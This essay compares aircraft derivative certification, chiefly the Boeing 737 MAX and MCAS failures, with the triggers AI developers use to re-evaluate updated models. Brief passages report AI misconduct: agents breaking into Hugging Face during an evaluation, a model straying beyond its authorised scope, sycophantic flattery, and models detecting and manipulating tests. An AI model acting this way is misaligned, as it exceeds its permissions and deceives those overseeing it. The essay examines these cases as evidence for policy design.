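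In its ballot on the 2024 report, Textron Aviation, which makes Cessna and Beechcraft aircraft, pointed out that most products had no proper safety analyses of the kind step 5 needs until 2012 or later. An old aircraft that has been changed many times is therefore likely to have the poorest records for tracing the effects of those changes. Textron also complained that the text had kept changing in the days before the vote, and warned that its literal wording might not match what members intended. The Brazilian manufacturer Embraer thought an extensive revision was necessary but expected the result to be complicated, and asked for thorough training. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association supported the report but did not want the new limits on substantial changes to hold back improvements to small aircraft already in service.

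The committee can only advise the FAA. In July 2026 it was still recommending amendments to both sections of the rule. The FAA would normally have to publish these amendments as a proposal and open them to comment before adopting them. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, proposed changes to its own version of the rule in 2024.

### Should derivatives keep their old rules?

The best argument for letting a changed aircraft meet the old rules is a good service record. The FAA wrote in 2000 that it made little sense to force changes on well-understood designs just to meet new standards. It made exceptions for standards written to fix a fault in the design being changed, and for cases where the service record was not relevant.

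A service record is good evidence about common failures but much weaker evidence about rare ones. For large aircraft, regulators generally expect any catastrophic failure to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. If a fleet flies 100 million hours without one, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 100 million hours (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or 30 times the target. The record also comes from the earlier version, so it is less relevant to whatever the manufacturer has changed.

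Letting modified aircraft meet older rules can also speed up safety improvements. The committee found several approved modifications that fitted small aircraft with engines that had 73% to 188% more horsepower, which in some cases helped the aircraft clear obstacles. If such a modification required a new type certificate, the applicant might also have to meet newer noise and emissions rules, and might abandon the project.

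Airlines also prefer derivatives because they can reduce training costs. Pilots need a separate qualification for each type of large aircraft, and training costs less if one qualification covers both the old and new versions. Familiar controls may also prevent mistakes. But these savings encourage manufacturers to keep an outdated cockpit, and pilots may be surprised if two versions look alike but behave differently.

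The argument against applying old rules is that many newer ones address hazards that regulators had missed or underestimated. Passengers on a newly built derivative may lack those protections. However, when the FAA reviewed large-aircraft projects, it found that some manufacturers had received exceptions but still made changes that nearly complied with the latest rules. Outsiders need to be able to check such claims, and the 2026 addendum recommends a process for public notice and comment on exceptions granted because compliance was impractical.

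Before the 2000 rule, European manufacturers proposed instead that regulators decide, as soon as they adopted a new standard, whether it also applied to changed, newly built or existing aircraft. This would replace private negotiations over each derivative. The FAA already did this for some standards, but replied that the costs and benefits also depended on the particular change. The two approaches work well together. Blanket requirements make sense for the most serious hazards, because a manufacturer cannot avoid them by keeping its changes just below the threshold for "significant". For other hazards, starting from today's rules and allowing narrow exceptions seems better than applying every new rule to every derivative.

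AI developers face a similar choice when they update a model launched under an older set of safety tests. They have less reason than aircraft makers to keep the old standard, because running a new test usually costs far less than redesigning a wing. Fixing any problems the test reveals may still be expensive.

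## How design changes escaped review in the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, on October 29, 2018 and March 10, 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Each time, new flight-control software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly forced the nose down because a single sensor was giving false readings. The FAA had reviewed the MAX as a derivative of the previous model and correctly classed it as a significant change. But partway through that review, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful without repeating its failure analysis. The FAA officials who decided what the pilots' manual should cover did not learn of the change until after the first crash.

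### Fifty years on one certificate

The FAA certified the original 737 in December 1967. The MAX was its 12th derivative, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In January 2011 the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that the company would probably design a new small aircraft rather than update the 737, and that customers saw little sense in putting new engines on an old aircraft. Airbus had just launched the A320neo, whose engines were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. That spring the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that he was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. Boeing then decided to put new engines on the 737.

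Boeing applied for an amended type certificate for the MAX in January 2012. In June it gave the FAA a list of 201 significant differences from the previous model, including 94 changes to aircraft systems and 56 to the airframe. The document mentioned MCAS briefly, as one of several software changes to the flight controls. In July the FAA classed the MAX as a significant change, so the latest rules applied by default. The agency issued the amended certificate on March 8, 2017. After the crashes, an FAA web page said the design had only "minor changes" from its predecessor.

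### Why larger engines led to MCAS

The 737 sits low to the ground, so the larger engines did not fit in the old position. Boeing mounted them higher and further forward, and lengthened the nose gear by about 8 inches. When the nose was high, the engine housings produced extra lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which tended to push the nose up further.

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, if it meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle (the angle of attack). Boeing designed MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s despite its new engines, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). When a sensor on the fuselage measured a high angle of attack, the software automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. No display showed the pilots that MCAS was active.

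### The redesign of March 2016

The first version of MCAS was for unusual manoeuvres at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, the New York Times reported in 2019.

Boeing later found that the MAX also needed MCAS near a stall at low speed to meet the FAA's requirements. The force that air exerts on the tail is roughly proportional to the square of the speed, so at half the speed the stabiliser has to move about four times as far to have the same effect. On March 30, 2016, the manager of the MAX programme and its chief project engineer approved a version that could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees per activation. The engineers also dropped the g-force condition, because g-forces are close to normal in a slow approach to a stall, and this left the angle of attack as the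 only trigger. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could now activate it.

MCAS could also act repeatedly. If a pilot used the electric trim switches to move the stabiliser back, the software reset and could act again a few seconds later, for as long as the false reading continued. Two uncorrected activations could take the stabiliser close to its nose-down limit. In its review of Boeing's repairs, the FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

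Boeing and the FAA failed to bring several things up to date after the redesign:

- **The failure analysis.** House investigators found that Boeing did not re-evaluate the system or analyse what would happen if one or more components failed.
- **The FAA's knowledge.** The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training did not.
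- **The pilots' manual.** Hours after the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed were thinking of the weaker version. House investigators could not tell whether anyone at Boeing had coordinated the redesign with this request.

The chief project engineer later told House investigators that when he approved MCAS, he did not know it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

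Other people at Boeing had noticed both problems. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, another engineer asked whether its repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot countering the software could gradually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, which is roughly what happened in both crashes.

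### The four-second assumption

Aircraft makers classify each possible failure by its likely consequences, and the class determines how much protection the design needs. Under US rules, no single failure may have catastrophic consequences. Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic, because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and correct it. This classification allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor.

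FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a failure within four seconds. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". At least six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018 recorded this finding. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared it with the FAA, airlines or their pilots, but acknowledged that the company was not legally required to do so.

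A Boeing test pilot presumably knew more about the aircraft than an airline pilot would, so the slow response was a good reason to test ordinary crews, although it did not prove that four seconds was unrealistic for most pilots. Boeing's simulator tests were also too easy. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in September 2019 that the company had simulated the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor failure that would cause it. On a real flight, the failed sensor's false readings would also set off other warnings.

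The evening before the Lion Air aircraft crashed, its pilots faced a stall warning from the shaking control column and conflicting airspeed and altitude readings while MCAS forced the nose down. A mechanic had just installed a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor, which a repair company in Florida had miscalibrated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). A third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, worked out what was happening and told the crew to switch off the electrical power to the stabiliser. This saved the aircraft, and they landed safely. The captain reported several of the warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had switched off the power.

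The next morning a different crew took off from Jakarta without that information. MCAS forced the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after takeoff. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, MCAS activated four times in about six minutes. The FAA had already issued an emergency directive on how to respond to this failure, but the crew still lost control.

Critics of the two airlines have pointed to their maintenance and pilot training, and the crew of the evening flight did recover from the fault. But that crew had a third pilot who was free to watch and think. Boeing's hazard assessment relied on two pilots recovering within seconds, without knowing that MCAS existed.

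### The exception for older cockpit warnings

Since 1982, most newly certified airliners have had a central system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. Boeing calls its version the Engine Indicating and Crew Alerting System (EICAS). The FAA's current rule on cockpit alerts requires, among other things, that a design prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts.

In June 2012 Boeing staff concluded that the 737's existing alerts would not comply with this rule, and that a compliant design would probably need EICAS. In a presentation, they warned of considerable cost, delay and extra pilot training, so they planned to ask for an exception on the grounds that the cost made compliance impractical. They suggested getting the finance department's help on "how to structure our cost story". The FAA granted the exception, and the 737 remained the only Boeing airliner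 on sale without EICAS.

The argument for the exception had some merit. The 737 had flown for decades with the older alerts, and keeping the cockpits alike had some safety value. But that record came from aircraft without MCAS. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor could produce confusing warnings on earlier 737s, but on the MAX it could also cause MCAS to move the stabiliser, so the quality of the warnings mattered more. People weighing the cost of complying with one rule can easily miss how it interacts with a change elsewhere in the aircraft.

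Some experts believe that EICAS would have reduced the pilots' confusion. That seems likely, although EICAS would not have stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser.

The MAX's approved design included an alert that told pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. A software error tied the alert to an optional display, so more than 80% of the fleet lacked a working alert and did not match the approved design. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. The FAA's acting head later explained that safety rules did not require the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design, it had to work on every MAX that Boeing built.

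### The aim of avoiding simulator training

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training, and it had a strong financial reason. In 2011 it had agreed to cut the price of each MAX sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required that training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options for another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million with that customer alone.

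The chief project engineer told House investigators that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective", and this objective affected several decisions. In 2013 Boeing's managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a backup airspeed indicator, partly because it might have led to a training requirement. According to the notes of a meeting that June, emphasising MCAS as a new function could lead to "a greater certification and training impact". Employees decided to describe it as an addition to the speed trim system, which adjusted the stabiliser on earlier 737s.

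Calling MCAS an extension of speed trim was technically defensible, and AirlineRatings also describes it that way. But the description left out how far the software could move the stabiliser and how many sensors it relied on. If the name of a change determines how closely regulators review it, manufacturers have an incentive to choose a name that makes the change sound minor.

### Boeing employees as the FAA's reviewers

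The FAA lets some employees of aircraft makers check compliance on its behalf. Boeing paid its "authorized representatives", but they were supposed to represent the FAA's interests. The arrangement saves the agency a lot of work and uses people who know the design well. But in a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

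House investigators documented four cases in the MAX programme in which Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA failed to represent its interests. One agreed with the plan to present MCAS as part of speed trim. Another raised concerns in 2016 about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, but only inside Boeing. Not every case broke the FAA's rules, which suggests that the rules on what these employees had to report were too weak.

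The FAA also has to understand each system reasonably well to decide which parts of a review to keep for itself. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), it understood too little about MCAS to properly assess the certification work that Boeing proposed. A decision to delegate also becomes out of date when the design changes. Someone at the FAA who was content to leave the review of a 0.6-degree system to Boeing might not have delegated the review of a 2.5-degree one.

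### What the investigators blamed

The investigation most critical of the derivative route was the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. In passages that the House Transportation Committee quotes, the panel concluded that the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, and that the process worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects, how new and old systems worked together, or how pilots would cope. The rule did not require anyone to analyse all the interactions across the aircraft.

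The panel also criticised the FAA for assigning too few specialists to the MAX, the Insurance Journal (2019) reported. The panel found that Boeing had withheld important information from pilots and regulators, according to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019).

The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, lists nine contributing factors. They include Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on a single sensor, the missing guidance in the manual, the miscalibrated replacement sensor and the incomplete maintenance log. KNKT noted that Boeing's assumptions had been consistent with industry guidelines. The amended type certificate is not among the nine factors, but KNKT was investigating one accident rather than the whole certification system. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), a summary of the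 findings, states that Boeing's design started the chain of events but that the crash would not have happened without the other factors.

The US House committee put more weight on concealment, schedule pressure and an FAA that was too close to Boeing. Its Democratic staff wrote the report, which the committee's Republicans called "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That is a reason to treat the report's broader judgements, such as "regulatory capture", with caution. Its account of events is less open to this objection because much of it comes from Boeing's own emails, presentations and test records.

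The Transportation Department inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. It attributed the weak oversight to gaps in communication and poor guidance on adding new technology to existing models. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reported that the inspector general also wanted the FAA to base its oversight of delegated work on risk.

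| Investigation | Faults in the derivative route | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Authorities Technical Review | Reviewers examined separate changes and missed their combined effects | Too few FAA specialists; pressure on delegated staff; withheld information |
| KNKT | None named directly | Wrong assumptions about pilots; single sensor; poor maintenance and records; crew errors |
| House Transportation Committee | An exception preserved outdated cockpit alerts | Concealment; schedule pressure; conflicts of interest |
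| DOT Office of Inspector General | Weak guidance on new technology in old models | Poor communication; weak oversight of delegation |

### Would a new type certificate have caught the fault?

If the FAA had treated the MAX as a new aircraft, all of it would have had to meet current rules, and Boeing would have needed modern cockpit alerts. Reviewers would also have had to consider the whole aircraft, and someone might have noticed how the sensor, the warnings and the stabiliser were connected.

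MCAS was new, so the FAA already had to review it, and no old rule exempted it. The fault got through review because Boeing assumed that pilots would react quickly, did not repeat its analysis after the redesign, and did not tell everyone who needed to know. The same engineers could have made these mistakes on a new aircraft if the same delegated staff had checked their work under the same guidance on pilot response times.

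The Boeing 787 is good evidence for this. It had a new type certificate, but regulators grounded it in January 2013 after two battery incidents. The NTSB found inadequate FAA oversight, flawed safety assumptions by Boeing, and critical deficiencies that both the FAA and Boeing's authorized representatives had missed. These are very similar to the problems with the MAX.

A new type certificate would not necessarily have led to simulator training, because the FAA decides pilot qualifications separately. For example, the Boeing 757 and 767 have different type certificates, but their pilots share a qualification. A special committee appointed by the US Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would not have made it safer. That conclusion goes a little too far, because better alerts might well have helped the crews. But a new certificate would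 probably have helped pilots survive the fault more than it would have helped reviewers find it.

A narrower trigger would have taken less work and been more likely to succeed. Any change in how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, how often it could act or which sensors it used could have required Boeing to redo the hazard assessment and inform every FAA office that had relied on the old one. This would still have failed if Boeing had reused the four-second assumption, so the new assessment would also have needed to include the 10-second test result.

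AI developers can create the same gap if they keep training a model while outside evaluators test an earlier checkpoint, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview.

### The 2020 law and the last two MAX models

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time they indicated a high angle of attack. The next month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Several of its provisions respond directly to what went wrong:

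- Manufacturers must give the FAA details of any system that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, including how it can fail.
- They must report any later design change that would materially alter what they have already submitted.
- The FAA must set several points during each project at which it checks whether a system has changed enough to count as new or unusual.
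- Manuals must describe these automatic systems.
- The FAA must approve new authorized representatives, and manufacturers must not interfere with their work.

The second and third provisions come closest to fixing the failure of March 2016, because they require reviewers to re-examine the design while it is still changing. But they depend on the manufacturer to recognise that a change is important and report it honestly.

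The act also barred the FAA from certifying airliners without modern crew alerts after December 2022. The MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions, were not ready by then. Congress lifted the deadline for them but required Boeing to add safety improvements to the whole MAX family.

The FAA certified the MAX 7 in August 2026 (Werner, 2026, *Boeing's Smallest 737 Max Variant Finally Achieves FAA Certification After A Decade*). The MAX 10 followed in October, after nearly 1,000 test flights. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* reports that it is the first airliner the FAA has certified under the full requirements of the 2020 act. The act still allows manufacturers to certify new models as derivatives of existing ones, and the MAX 10 also has an amended type certificate. Boeing says the law required more thorough documentation of its safety assessments and an evaluation of human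 factors.

The MAX 10 has an improved system for detecting false angle-of-attack readings, and Boeing must also give pilots a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. These improvements are still less than a full EICAS. Newly certificated 737s must have them from October 2027. Boeing had delivered nearly 2,500 MAX aircraft by the end of September 2026, and those already in service must be updated by October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash.

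## Developers' own triggers for re-evaluating an updated model

The companies that build the most advanced AI models decide for themselves which updates need new tests for dangerous capabilities. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. A full round of testing can take about a month and may involve outside experts or laboratory studies. Companies therefore run full tests on some updates, and less demanding automated tests or none on the rest.

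Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI decide whether to re-evaluate an updated model mainly by whether the update has made it more capable. A similar rule at Boeing would have triggered a review when the company increased how far MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, could move the stabiliser. It might not have triggered one when Boeing let MCAS activate on the angle of attack alone, because that change affected when the software acted rather than how much it could do.

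### Google DeepMind's two-part test

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tests each new frontier model before its first release outside the company. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), this "critical capability assessment" measures how close the model is to levels at which it could contribute to severe harm, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. A later version needs another full assessment if both of these are true:

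1. The model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
2. Google believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

The second condition means Google does not have to retest a model because of irrelevant improvements, such as better Welsh translation, which do not affect the case that the model cannot help build a weapon. An update that makes the model better at troubleshooting laboratory work may invalidate that case, especially if the old version was only just below the threshold.

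Google checks the first condition by running "material capability change assessments" on various checkpoints when a post-training run finishes. It compares each checkpoint with the last one that had a full assessment, so small gains cannot accumulate unnoticed as they can along a chain of medical-device predicates. The comparison uses the model's provenance, size, input and output types, and scores on general capability benchmarks.

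For the second condition, Google may also run light versions of its "early warning evaluations", which test for specific threats. The light versions include automated benchmarks that can confirm the model is still below the relevant level. The full versions are more demanding because Google tries to give the model the tools and computing power that a real system built on it would have.

General benchmarks are a sensible first screen, but they can miss narrow gains. Training a model on a large set of security problems might make it much better at hacking while barely changing its average score. Google would probably catch this if it ran the light evaluations on every checkpoint, but the framework leaves them optional. Google can also skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as a release to a few trusted testers, if its governance body accepts the remaining risk.

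### Anthropic's move from numbers to judgement

Anthropic used to have a more precise rule. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. That meant either of two things:

- On automated tests in risky areas, its performance had improved by the equivalent of at least four times the effective compute.
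- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

Effective compute combines the amount of computation used in training with improvements in training methods. A fourfold increase means the new model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training computation. Because Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed, small gains multiplied across updates. Three updates that each raised effective compute 1.5 times would produce a total increase of about 3.4 times, which would not have triggered an assessment, but a fourth would bring the total to about 5.1 times, which would have.

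Anthropic measured the six-month limit in calendar time because it had no good way to estimate how much fine-tuning had improved a model. This measure is crude, since one month of reinforcement learning can matter more than the previous five, but outsiders can check it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive, could also order an assessment at any time. Otherwise, a model below both limits needed no further testing.

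The interval was originally three months. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted to finishing one round of evaluations three days late, and said the delay had improved the quality of the evaluations. It extended the interval because the shorter one had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped both criteria. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It does not publish one with each release. Between reports, it must publish an analysis of an individual model in two situations:

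- It releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
- It finds that a model in internal use could pose risks of misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

Anthropic's rule used to determine when it had to test a model, and now determines when it has to publish an analysis. Anthropic still tests models between reports and publishes the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its releases. But it no longer defines "significantly" with a number, so outsiders cannot work out in advance which releases will require an analysis.

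The baseline has also become less fixed. An analysis in a system card counts as a public analysis, so each release can raise the level that the next one has to exceed. Small gains can therefore add up without an off-cycle analysis. The regular Risk Reports limit this problem because Anthropic has to reconsider all its public models at least twice a year.

### OpenAI's "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold

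Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI compares an update with fixed capability thresholds rather than with an earlier model. The framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, if the company's existing safeguards report does not address the associated risks. The thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and the "Critical" level if it creates a new kind of threat.

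Besides new frontier models, the framework covers two kinds of update:

- Incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) whose capabilities have increased by an "unexpectedly significant" amount.
- Significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

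The second item is useful because a model can become more dangerous when it gets new tools or when users can remove its safeguards. The first is circular, because OpenAI has to measure an update's capabilities to find out whether they have increased unexpectedly, but the framework requires those measurements only for models it already covers. If a model was below the High threshold, OpenAI's fine-tuned or compressed versions of it will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe their capabilities have increased significantly.

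When a model is covered, OpenAI first runs automated "scalable evaluations", each with a preset score indicating that the model may have crossed a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for a "deep dive", which might include expert red teaming or a laboratory study. The group also decides whether ambiguous cases are covered. OpenAI introduced this two-stage approach partly because it was releasing improved models more often.

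OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to meet its legal obligations, including those under California law and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework partly solves the circularity problem by providing for "light touch" evaluations when OpenAI releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have materially changed. However, OpenAI only commits to running these "from time to time". For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the published safety report. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month.

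Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18 that a new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* was on the way. A month earlier, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But OpenAI first placed a model at that level on September 1, in *Path to Astra*, which still linked to the 2025 framework.

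| Framework | What triggers a fresh assessment or analysis | What the update is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2026 | A capability gain that could undermine the case for accepting the risk | The last checkpoint with a full assessment |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | The last model with a comprehensive assessment |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A public model that is "significantly more capable"; otherwise a report every three to six months | All models whose risks it has analysed publicly |
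| OpenAI, 2025 | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address | Fixed capability thresholds |

### Three incremental releases

Anthropic's old rule did not require further testing of Claude Opus 4.1 for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic released the model in August 2025, about eleven weeks after Claude Opus 4 and well short of the six-month criterion. In an addendum to the Opus 4 system card, the company judged that the new model did not reach the compute criterion either. Anthropic ran a selection of the tests anyway and kept the model under ASL-3, the set of safeguards it had already applied to Opus 4.

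Anthropic handled this small update reasonably by carrying over the strict safeguards and using the new tests to check that the old conclusions still held. If it had done only what the rule required, it would have had much less evidence that the update was as small as it seemed.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was harder to classify. Anthropic had to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It concluded that the model could not, but acknowledged that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

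In addition to relying on that conclusion, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It had promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to write one for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. This is a good way to handle doubt about a threshold, because the company did some of the work that crossing it would have required without first having to settle whether the model had crossed it. The case also shows that a version number is a poor guide to the size of a change, since the step from 4.5 to 4.6 was enough for Anthropic to write a new risk report.

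OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If that report is right, the problem was the model's behaviour, and OpenAI could have found it even if GPT-6.1 had been no more capable than GPT-6.

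### When behaviour changes but capability does not

An update can make a model more dangerous without making it more capable. Suppose a model writes a working cyberattack in 40% of attempts when it doesn't refuse, both before and after an update. If the update lowers its refusal rate for such requests from 99% to 90%, the share that produce a working attack rises from 0.4% to 4%. A capability test run with refusals removed would still give 40% for both versions.

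OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities using a version of the model that almost never refuses, and Anthropic's 2025 policy also called for testing without safety mechanisms. The reason is that refusals can hide what a model is able to do, and attackers often find ways around them. But this means the tests can barely detect a change in refusals.

Google's two-part test has a related gap, because its first condition covers only gains in capability. That makes sense for a model far below every threshold, when Google's case for accepting the risk depends on what the model cannot do. Once a model has reached a threshold, the case depends on safeguards or, for some misalignment risks, on the model being very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies in question. An update could completely undermine that case by weakening the safeguards or creating those tendencies, but it would not meet the first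 condition if the model were no more capable. Google could fix this by requiring a new assessment when any change, including one in behaviour, could materially undermine the case.

Anthropic's current policy covers behaviour better for internal models than for public ones. The trigger for internal models refers to the risks they pose, so it could apply to a model that had become more deceptive but no more capable. The trigger for public models refers only to capability, so if a public model's behaviour got worse, Anthropic might not have to publish an analysis until the next Risk Report, which could be months away. The Risk Reports do cover behaviour, and Anthropic promises to track and report noteworthy departures from the safeguards they describe.

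OpenAI's governance framework has the broadest trigger. A serious incident, or anything else that materially undermines the case for accepting a model's risks, can lead to a new assessment. OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that case. This could work well for behaviour if some of the conditions were measurable, such as the refusal rate for requests about weapons falling below a set minimum. An incident is a much worse trigger because the harm may already have happened by then.

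Companies also run ordinary safety evaluations on their updates, and these can detect changes in refusals that a framework's triggers miss. But these evaluations cover only the behaviour that someone has thought to test, and no capability trigger would have flagged the flattery that OpenAI's April 2025 update introduced into GPT-4o.

OpenAI says that since the Hugging Face attack it has required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI also measures how reliably its monitoring systems can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If every post-training refresh had to pass these reviews again, OpenAI would re-evaluate an updated model's behaviour even when its capabilities had not improved.

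Behaviour triggers have weaknesses of their own. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use, and Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Monitoring models in use helps with this but adds a large computing overhead, which Constantin puts at about 20% of compute for OpenAI's new monitoring. Developers need both kinds of trigger, because a behaviour test can miss a dangerous ability that the model has not yet used.

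### Waiting for a jump in capability

Critics of capability triggers argue that by the time tests show a clear jump in capability, the dangerous model already exists and people may be using it. The frameworks include a safety margin intended to prevent this. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to flag models that could reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google can lower the thresholds or test more often.

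A safety buffer only works if the developer can estimate how fast capabilities will grow. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a tested model and the danger level. Anthropic later admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. It relied on rough predictions instead and removed the number from the policy.

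Early tests can also underestimate a model's capabilities. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after more evaluations, the company concluded that it did. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. For the same reason, a developer should sometimes retest a model that has not changed.

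For models that can act on their own, first internal use is probably a more important deadline for testing than public release. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation, so a trigger linked to public release would have been too late to prevent it. OpenAI's framework can apply to checkpoints during development if the company forecasts a severe risk, and it also covers some systems that only OpenAI staff use. Google tests checkpoints throughout development, but its rule for full assessments refers to external releases.

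### The meaning of "material" and the case for discretion

All three companies use words such as "material", "significant" and "meaningful" without giving a number, and they decide themselves whether an update qualifies. This gives them the same conflict of interest as device makers that classify their own changes. It also makes the rules hard to enforce, because an outsider can hardly prove that a model is "significantly more capable" if the company disagrees, whereas anyone could have checked whether Anthropic had exceeded its old six-month limit.

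The companies have fairly good reasons for wanting discretion. Google points out that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing and that its judgements will often be partly subjective. Anthropic found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. It has also had to revise its definition of dramatically accelerated AI research twice since February 2026, and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A precise trigger based on a bad measure could lead a company to test harmless updates thoroughly and miss dangerous ones.

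Developers can also change the frameworks themselves, including by removing a trigger they find inconvenient. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, though it does publish a record of its changes. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the capabilities it tracks, saying it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. It also abandoned an earlier promise not to release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) found experts divided over the new version, with some praising its clearer risk categories.

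The FDA's device rule has the same difficulty, which the agency eases with worked examples, written reasons and inspections. AI developers could adopt the first two immediately. Google, for instance, could describe ten past updates, say which led to a full assessment, and explain why the others did not.

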